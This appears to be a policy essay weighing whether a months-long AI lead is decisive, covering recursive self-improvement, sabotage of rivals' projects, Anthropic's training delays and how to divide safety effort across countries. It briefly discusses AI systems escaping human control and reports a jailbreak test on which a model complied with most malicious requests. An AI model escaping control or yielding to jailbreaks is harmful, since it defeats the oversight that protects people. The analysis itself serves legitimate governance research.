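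Anthropic makes a more modest case. In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American companies release a model that is as big a jump as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their computer systems and write the rules for AI, and the lead attracts allies and researchers, who help extend it. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster and sells it cheaply abroad, and the United States gets no security advantage from developing the technology first.

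Neither scenario ends in conquest. The second one resembles the present, since American companies were only several months ahead when Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic evidently doesn't think a lead of that size settles much by itself. It expects lasting effects from a lead two or three times as long, so its scenarios support premise 3 only if the lag grows or progress speeds up greatly.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

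AI is already helping to build better AI, but that doesn't guarantee an explosion, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how much AI has to help to outweigh this difficulty. It defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

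Let $A$ be the efficiency of the best algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve them, and $C$ the capability of the resulting AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration in algorithms is self-sustaining if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below one, which is why steady progress there has required more and more researchers. The second term covers the loop in which better algorithms make a more capable AI, which then finds even better algorithms.

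Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is strong enough if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual increase per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents.

A rough calculation shows why 9 per cent isn't enough. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Suppose that 1 per cent more research effort eventually produces 1 per cent more efficiency. A one-point gain then makes research 9 per cent more productive, which eventually adds about 0.6 points. Those 0.6 points add about another third of a point, and the gains keep shrinking until they total about 2.4 points, including the original one. If each point made research a little over 15 per cent more productive, it would lead to at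 least one more point, and the gains would not shrink.

AI can therefore speed up progress considerably without making it self-sustaining. The threshold is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope and think the 9 per cent has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them list possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or of chips for experiments, but don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these. They can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

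#### What the autumn's results add

Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation before METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had almost doubled, mostly because of AI. That increase seems hard to reconcile with the staff's claim that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains how both could be true in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for a smaller effect,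 which gives a range of four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up some easy ideas at the faster pace.

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in years, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her simple model, it is hard to keep accelerating. For overall progress to reach four times its original speed, algorithmic progress would have to be seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour. Going from double to quadruple speed would mean multiplying researchers' productivity by a further factor of more than five, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

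The new productivity figures don't clearly meet the 15 per cent threshold either. The Indian Express reports that staff credited the latest internal model with twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If Anthropic's models gain about two ECI points a month, they gain six to nine points in a few months. A doubling over that many points is 8 to 12 per cent a point, which is close to the older estimate. But the new figure is based on informal polls, and the threshold could easily be wrong by as much as the gap between the two.

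According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR cautioned that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year.

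Anthropic changed its position within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of capability progress. In August the company found no sustained doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said that those models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that said the model itself probably didn't meet it.

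The filing was part of Anthropic's preparation to sell shares to the public. Such a company has a legal reason to disclose risks early and a commercial reason to advertise fast progress, so the announcement adds little to METR's evidence. It is also a forecast of a doubling, a much weaker claim than self-sustaining acceleration.

On this evidence, the acceleration at Anthropic is probably real and may well continue, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself. If progress at the frontier is now twice as fast, the doubling time has fallen from four months to two. If the lag also stays at seven months, the leader's advantage rises from 3.4-fold to 11-fold, which is large but still far below 128-fold.

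Some of a leader's advantage might not be usable outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help optimise AI systems, from "broad" ones, which are valuable in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at running a factory or planning a naval campaign. A leader in that position would have only a small advantage in power despite being far ahead on benchmarks.

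### Invention without adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading important technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools through one industry after another, trained many mechanical engineers to use them, and became the leading economic power. If AI works the same way, a lead of several months in models is trivial, because adoption takes decades.

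In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a similar objection to claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why the discussion leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Anthropic partly agrees. It ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the competition but says that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster.

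Suppose a leader builds a model eight months before a follower and then needs 24 months to put it to use across its army and industry. A follower that needs only 12 months finishes 20 months after the leader built its model, four months before the leader does. A lead in models becomes a lead in power only if it is longer than the extra time the leader needs for adoption. It isn't clear, however, that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Qian thinks many claims about China's strengths in AI come from "mistaking ambitions as achievements".

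The best reply to Ding is that transformative AI could do much of the work of adopting itself. Machine tools spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them and redesign factories around them. An AI that can do an engineer's job can help redesign the factory, and adding more such AI engineers doesn't require a decade of schooling. Anthropic expects a government to be able to put a new military capability into use within weeks. This is plausible for hacking and intelligence analysis, which need only computers, and much less plausible for anything that requires new ships or aircraft.

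Ding's argument is strong against the claim that a lead of months would settle which country has the larger economy, but weaker if the leading country uses those months for a few things that require little adoption, such as breaking into a rival's military networks. Negele and colleagues find that experts disagree about how far AGI would change existing power structures, and the difference between these two kinds of outcome seems to be one of the main reasons.

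### Rivals can interfere

States that are behind in AI don't have to catch up before they can act against the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to dominate others through AI would face sabotage. Rivals could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its data centres or power supply with computer viruses, and bomb them as a last resort. If every major state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

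Sabotage tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. When the leader is only six months ahead, however, a six-month delay to its programme removes the whole lead.

The threat has several weaknesses. A saboteur has to know that the project exists, and a software explosion could happen inside data centres that look the same as they did the month before. The leader can keep copies of its model in several places. Bombing an American data centre could also start a war, so the United States might not believe that China would do it. Faster progress weakens the threat further, because a rival that takes four months to discover a project and agree on a response has missed one doubling at the present pace, but four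 at a pace of one a month.

Even an uncertain threat of sabotage matters for premises 3 and 4. A state can sabotage a project without having a good model of its own, so a long lag doesn't necessarily prevent it from affecting the outcome during the decisive period. As with other kinds of retaliation, this applies to Russia as well as China, so the actors who shape the outcome aren't all under US or Chinese jurisdiction.

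### Spending the lead on caution

A leader might also choose to give up some of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has done on its own. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

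Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 90-day wait would leave its researchers always working with a model about two generations old. This would slow the feedback loop by delaying when each better AI starts to improve the next one. A two-week wait would have a much smaller effect.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese companies by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google. A careful American company therefore risks falling behind an American rival long before it falls behind a Chinese one.

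Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's claimed training-run delay because outsiders never saw the original date and can't check when the run starts, and Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. The article accepts that the company probably delayed something, since it had already disclosed a delay to investors and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions an earlier, longer delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead by doing so.

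These examples show that a leader will sometimes accept a delay of weeks or months, but not that it would do so when it had much more to gain from leading or believed a rival was about to overtake it. If leaders do slow down, however, the decisive period gets longer and more followers arrive before it ends. This is one way successful safety work in the United States could make premise 3 false.

### Outcomes that happen once and outcomes that recur

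People who argue about whether a short lead is decisive often have different outcomes in mind. Some outcomes depend on who builds a given AI first. If one state used its lead to disarm all its rivals permanently, nobody who built the same AI a year later could reverse that. Others depend on AI reaching a dangerous level of capability, whoever gets there first. Once AI can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the risk returns every time another developer reaches that level or another group gets hold of such a model.

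| Outcome | Who determines it | What the lag does |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting dominance by one state or company | The leader, unless rivals stop it | Can shut followers out |
| Loss of control of the first very capable system | Its developer and that developer's government | Leaves followers little influence |
| Loss of control of a later system | Each developer in turn | Gives time to share safety methods |
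| Help with cyberattacks | Everyone who builds, publishes or steals a capable enough model | Gives time to repair software |
| Help with making pathogens | The same people | Gives time to prepare defences |

Loss of control appears twice because a failure by the first developer can be final, but its success doesn't necessarily prevent a later failure by someone else. If the first developer's system escapes human control and can't be stopped, later developers may never get to build their own. If the first developer keeps control, the second can still lose control of an equally dangerous system six months later. Safety at the frontier would then have delayed the loss of control by six months, unless the leader shared its methods, persuaded others to stop, or used its own AI to contain theirs.

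Premise 4 is strongest for the first two rows. The first transformative AI will very probably come from a developer in the United States, or possibly China, and the people with the most control over it will be the developer's staff and government. This supports concentrating on the leading state but not giving China equal weight, because China's developers would normally build it second. China matters to these outcomes because it could steal the system, sabotage it or pressure its developer.

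For the outcomes in the last three rows, being first matters less than what each later developer does. The Chinese companies that publish powerful models therefore matter a great deal, as does France's Mistral. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Once a model like that becomes dangerously capable, it matters little that an American company reached the same level eight months earlier with better safeguards.

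Premise 3 concerns the "most lasting" outcomes, so it is fair to exclude some recurring dangers, such as ordinary cyberattacks. It is less fair to exclude an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions of people whether it came from the first capable model or the fifth. The premise is therefore plausible for dominance and for loss of control of the first system if progress becomes much faster than it is now, but it is mostly false for misuse.

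### The cyber case

When a danger recurs, the lag is the time available to prepare. The clearest case so far is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners through Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that they could look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. That month, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025.

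OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company sold commercially, reached a similar level later in April. But an attacker who uses a commercial model has to get past the company's safeguards and risks losing the account. The more important date for defenders is when somebody publishes a model of that level for anyone to download.

British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level by late July. By October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Six to seven months before October is March or early April, just before or around the launch of Mythos Preview. If open-weight developers needed six or seven months to match Mythos Preview itself, they would have done so between 7 October and 7 November. If they take as long as scaling01 expected for general capability, they will match it between late December and March 2027. Defenders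 with access to Mythos Preview therefore had six to 11 months before open-weight models caught up.

Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how quickly the defender can update its software. A browser can update itself on most computers within weeks. Suppose a water company updates its control systems once a year, on a date unrelated to AI releases, and the necessary fixes are available immediately. The company has a 50 per cent chance of updating in time with six months' warning, and a 92 per cent chance with 11 months. Some equipment never gets updates, and a longer lag would help its owners only if they used the time to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

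Access matters as much as time. Anthropic chose the partners, so a bank in Brazil or a hospital in Poland could benefit from the partners' repairs to common software but couldn't use the model to check its own software. The hospital's useful preparation time started only when a company sold it a model good enough to do that checking.

Faster progress should help defenders who have access to the leading models. If open-weight models reach a dangerous level seven months after the leader, the defenders' best models will by then be 3.4 times ahead in time horizon at the present pace, or 128 times ahead if horizons double every month. Defenders could use these models to find and repair weaknesses that the attackers' models can't yet detect. This works only as long as the lag holds and people install the repairs.

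A leader that uses the same head start for cyberattacks can also gain an advantage that outlasts the lead. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. An intruder who gets in during a lead of a few months can leave hidden ways to return, and repairing the original weakness doesn't remove them. The United States could do the same to China. In either case, the victim can eventually find the intruder or replace the system.

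Preparation is much slower for biological attacks. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was a record, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Nobody can start making a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has not yet designed. A lag of seven months would give companies that sell synthetic DNA enough time to start screening their orders, if governments had the rules ready, but it would be too short to install better ventilation in most public buildings or to build factories for protective equipment.

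## Dividing effort between frontier states and the rest

Premise 5 needs a claim about the value of the next unit of effort, such as one more grant or one more year of somebody's work. Even if every lasting outcome depended on people in the United States and China, it wouldn't follow that the next person should work there, because an important place can still have little use for another adviser.

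Crowding is one reason to put some effort into states outside the frontier. Suppose decisions in Washington matter ten times as much as decisions in Brussels, but twenty times as many people already work on AI safety in Washington. If the good one more person does is inversely proportional to the number already there, that person does half as much good in Washington as in Brussels. Leicht observes that technologists and national security specialists have moved to US and China policy, and that few people who take advanced AI seriously care what happens to middle powers.

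Poor access has the same effect. A Polish lawyer with no American contacts and no chance of a security clearance would learn less and persuade fewer people in Washington than in Warsaw. In Beijing, a foreigner who doesn't speak Mandarin could hardly advise officials.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose timelines are either short or long, and the next unit of effort has these values. All four numbers are invented.

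| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | 10 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 6 |

If timelines are short, states other than the United States and China will still be behind when the decisive period ends, so safety effort there achieves little. If timelines are long, those states will have had time to build companies and institutions, and many of today's contacts in Washington will have left office.

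If $p$ is the probability of short timelines, the next unit is worth $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ in frontier states and $p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 5p$ elsewhere. Frontier states win when

$$4 + 6p > 6 - 5p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{11} \approx 18\%.$$

The threshold is low because working elsewhere when timelines turn out short loses 9, while working in a frontier state when they turn out long loses only 2. Someone who thinks timelines are probably long can therefore still have good reason to favour frontier states. The AI Futures Project's forecasters assign far more than 18 per cent probability to timelines of a few years, though someone who trusts the survey medians might assign less than 18 per cent.

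If $p$ is one half, effort is worth 7 in frontier states and 3.5 elsewhere, so the Polish lawyer should stay in Poland if she would be less than half as effective in Washington as at home.

A single number for each place hides differences between kinds of work. Leicht thinks attempts to regulate American companies from abroad have hurt safety advocates in the United States, who are often accused of wanting to import European ideas of governance. If he is right, some work elsewhere has negative value. Helping a middle power defend itself against misuse could be worth more than 1 even on a short timeline, since that danger recurs with each new developer.

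### When each extra person adds less

The example so far assumes that the hundredth person adds as much as the first, which favours sending everyone to the same place. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggests a more realistic assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might take anywhere from ten people to ten thousand, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 people to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so each extra person adds ten times as much in the smaller group.

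With logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit is the place's value from the example divided by the effort already there. The best split makes the next unit equally valuable in both places. If a share $x$ goes to frontier states and $p$ is one half,

$$\frac{7}{x} = \frac{3.5}{1-x}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

| Probability of short timelines | Value in frontier states | Value elsewhere | Best share for frontier states |
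|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 18% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 30% | 5.8 | 4.5 | 56% |
| 50% | 7 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 80% | 8.8 | 2 | 81% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

At the 18 per cent threshold, effort is now split evenly between frontier states and the rest. Below it, frontier states get less than half, but never less than 40 per cent. Even someone certain of short timelines would put 9 per cent into the other states. That 9 per cent is partly a result of using a logarithm, which makes the first small amount of effort anywhere extremely valuable, and this isn't always true in practice.

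The two-thirds share applies to everyone's combined effort. Suppose 100 people work on AI governance, 80 of them in frontier states. The next person is worth 7/80 there and 3.5/20 elsewhere, which is twice as much. The next 20 people should therefore all work elsewhere, which would leave 80 out of 120 in frontier states. A small funder who gives two-thirds of its own money to Washington on the basis of this share is misapplying the model.

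The campaign group ControlAI has to decide how to divide its effort between frontier states and the rest. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give the group a real chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence within a few years. In an online discussion of the plan, the group said it had assumed that 60 per cent of its advertising money would go to the United States. A critic wanted at least 90 per cent of the group's growth to be in the United States.

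In the example, with $p$ at one half, a 90 per cent share makes sense only if effort elsewhere is worth about 0.6 on a long timeline instead of 6. The critic argued that such effort is worth less because American politicians and voters take little notice of what other countries do about AI, so leading by example won't work. Two people can therefore agree about when transformative AI will arrive and still divide their money very differently.

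### If followers catch up quickly

The values for short timelines assume that other states are still behind when the decisive period ends. If they catch up sooner, their governments can influence the outcome even on a short timeline. As a simple case, suppose effort then has the same values as on a long timeline, 4 and 6. Concentration now needs a short timeline and slow catch-up together. If $q$ is the probability that followers catch up in time, given a short timeline, frontier states win when

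$$p(1-q) > \tfrac{2}{11}.$$

If $p$ is one half, they win unless $q$ is above 64 per cent. The best share for frontier states falls from 67 to 54 per cent when $q$ is 50 per cent, and to 40 per cent when followers are sure to catch up in time.

This probably overstates the effect. A country that builds transformative AI three months after the leader will still have had no time to write new laws or train more officials. If effort is worth 7 in frontier states and 3 elsewhere when catch-up is fast, the share falls only to 55 per cent, even if followers are certain to catch up.

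How quickly trailing states catch up matters most to people who are confident that timelines are short. Someone certain of a short timeline would put 91 per cent of effort into frontier states if trailing states caught up slowly, and between 40 and 70 per cent if they caught up fast. That person has more reason to study the lag between states than to refine their timeline forecast.

### Should short timelines get extra weight?

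Some people give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify, because fewer people will have had a chance to act if transformative AI comes soon. The debate grew out of earlier research on when to do different kinds of safety work. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may later find that another mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

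He thought that work to increase later effort could be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work in the following decades. He also favoured early education and early decisions about direction. He gave this advice assuming that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If it is two years away, recruitment has little time to produce more work, and most of the reasons to postpone direct work no longer apply.

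Nearsightedness about the future also affects the choice of country. Someone who moves to Washington in 2026 because of a decision expected in 2028 can predict fairly well which officials and companies will matter, while anyone picking a country for its importance in 2046 is mostly guessing.

Cotton-Barratt put the case for weighting early scenarios into numbers. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years, $S$, with work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that, $L$. The ratio of their values is

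$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each scenario, $n$ measures how relevant present work will be, and $r$ is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but expected ten times as much work on the problem if AI came late. The product of the medians is 3.3, which implies that the next unit of work was about three times as valuable when aimed at the early scenario.

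Five to eight people supplied each estimate, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest answers together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's answers to another's could reverse the conclusion.

Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work attracts more work. If someone increases the total work on a problem by 1 per cent today, and the total keeps growing exponentially, it will still be 1 per cent higher whenever AI arrives, so extra time no longer dilutes the contribution. On the median estimates, work for the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work for the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and favoured a mixture of work, with somewhat more on early scenarios than was being done at the time.

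His "soon" period runs to 2035, so it includes most of what people in 2026 call short timelines and many of what they call long ones. The same method works for closer dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If the total amount of safety work has grown at those rates and continues to do so, the total by 2036 will be two to six times the total by 2028. On Cotton-Barratt's first model, the next unit of work is therefore two to six times as valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2028 as it is if transformative AI arrives in 2036.

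In the invented example, this extra weight lowers the threshold from 18 per cent to 9 per cent, or even 4. But a value of 10 for short timelines may already reflect how few people will have acted by then. If so, adding the weight would count the same advantage twice.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists further reasons for focusing on short timelines and for focusing on longer ones. One reason to focus on short timelines is that most of the danger may lie there. If, hypothetically, AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it arrives early and 5 per cent if it arrives late, then early arrival accounts for 80 per cent of the danger. But if early arrival is almost certain to end badly, this reasoning favours longer timelines, because effort does most when the outcome could go either way.

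Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast instead of the median. For someone who gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2036, that means planning for around 2032. A new law in Brussels or Seoul could plausibly take effect by then, so even leaning towards short timelines doesn't rule out legislation outside the United States and China.

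Forethought adds that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards. Its two authors guess that this value would be 29 or 54 per cent higher if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because they think a very fast transition would concentrate power. On the higher guess, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would do as much good as reducing it by just over one and a half points in the earlier one. They admit that they might have ranked the cases differently on another day.

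These considerations don't come close to settling how much extra weight short timelines deserve. A moderate weight, perhaps double, seems reasonable for people whose work can have an effect immediately, but it is hard to justify for someone who needs five years of training first.

### How much can governance achieve in a hurry?

The usual objection to relying on European law if timelines are short, that legislation is too slow, also applies to Congress. A short timeline limits what anyone can achieve in Washington or Beijing. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) was 70 per cent confident that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI arrived before 2030, and recommended promoting a security mindset inside companies instead. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept safety regulation has a reason to plan for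 longer timelines.

If haste reduces the value of all governance work on short timelines by 70 per cent, the values in the example fall from 10 and 1 to 3 and 0.3. Work on frontier states is still worth ten times as much as work on the rest if the timeline is short, but preparing for a short timeline now gains much less. The threshold therefore rises from 18 to 43 per cent. When $p$ is one half, the best split is nearly even, with 53 per cent going to frontier states.

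Governments sometimes act fast. The US Commerce Department planned for its November 2026 rule on rented chips to take effect three days after its release, and a company can change its safety practices without waiting for a legislature. The people best placed to influence such decisions already have the necessary jobs and contacts. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, an early forum discussion of this question, points out that on short timelines safety advocates know which projects will probably build transformative AI, and some already work on them. Forethought similarly thinks direct work on short timelines does the most good when experienced people can start at once. This supports keeping such people in Washington and San Francisco, but it is a much weaker reason to send a student who would arrive in 2029.

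The objection is stronger for China. Delaney thinks US policy matters on nearly all timelines, while Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more on medium and long ones. Forethought expects that building a strong group of AI safety researchers and organisations in China would take a long time, and that Chinese attitudes to safety are more likely to matter later. One Forethought author puts the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China at 95 per cent on a 2027 timeline, 80 per cent on a 2035 timeline and 50 per cent on a 2045 timeline.

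A short timeline therefore mainly favours work on American companies and agencies. Talks between the two governments might produce results within a year or two, but most other work in China takes about as long to produce them as work in Brussels or Seoul. An organisation that divides its budget evenly between Washington and Beijing because time is short is probably spending too much on Beijing.

Long timelines don't guarantee influence in frontier states either. Forethought notes that many safety advocates work at the leading American companies or collaborate with them. These advocates would probably have less access if a government took over development, and less still if the leading projects moved to China. This is another reason for the 4 in the example to be lower than the 10.

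### Effort that can move later

Delaney argues that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than switching back. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, there will still be time to change plans, but nobody can go back and do work that was needed in 2028. This is a good argument for effort that can be redirected.

Suppose a funder has two equal budgets, one to spend now and one in 2030. There is a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives before 2030, in which case the second budget comes too late to matter. Otherwise, timelines are long and the funder can send the whole second budget to other states. With the values from the example and logarithmic returns, the best plan puts about 90 per cent of the first budget in frontier states, compared with 67 per cent for a funder who must choose one split for both budgets. If timelines turn out long, 45 per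 cent of the total will have gone to frontier states, close to the ideal 40.

If work elsewhere succeeds only when it starts now, the best share of the first budget for frontier states falls to 62 per cent. Money that arrives in Brussels in 2030 may be useless because nobody will have trained the staff or founded the institute that could spend it. The second budget then has to go to frontier states whatever happens, so the first has to cover all the work elsewhere.

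Money is the easiest kind of effort to redirect, and general skills such as research or management transfer fairly well. Ord recommended building up such flexible resources because they remain useful when the main danger changes. But Forethought doubts that funders could spend tens of billions of dollars well on a short timeline, since new projects need time to hire and train people. A funder that has run out of good projects in Washington could save its remaining money.

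Careers, language skills and institutions are much harder to move. An official who has spent ten years in the German interior ministry can't transfer that seniority to the US Commerce Department. The US State Department gives its diplomats about 88 weeks of full-time classes to learn Mandarin, so someone who started in January 2027 would finish in the autumn of 2028 and would still have to build contacts. Effort in a frontier state can therefore be as slow and hard to redirect as effort elsewhere.

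Age matters for the same reason. Delaney advises people in frontier companies and key government posts to focus on very short timelines, and high-school students to focus on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. A 17-year-old in Seoul will probably have little influence anywhere in 2028. It is more useful for her to compare the careers she could have by 2036, and staying in South Korea may well be the better choice. Leicht thinks a very large number of talented people who want to help their home countries end up in US-focused work, partly because the main training programmes offered them little else.

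Some work outside the United States and China can be done quickly enough to be useful even if timelines are fairly short. Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which took about a year. A small team could help write it without anyone committing to a career in Brussels.

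This example leaves out other reasons people may have to work elsewhere, such as family, citizenship and a wish to protect their own country. Another possible reason is the technical governance research that *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* recommends to people outside the main AI centres.
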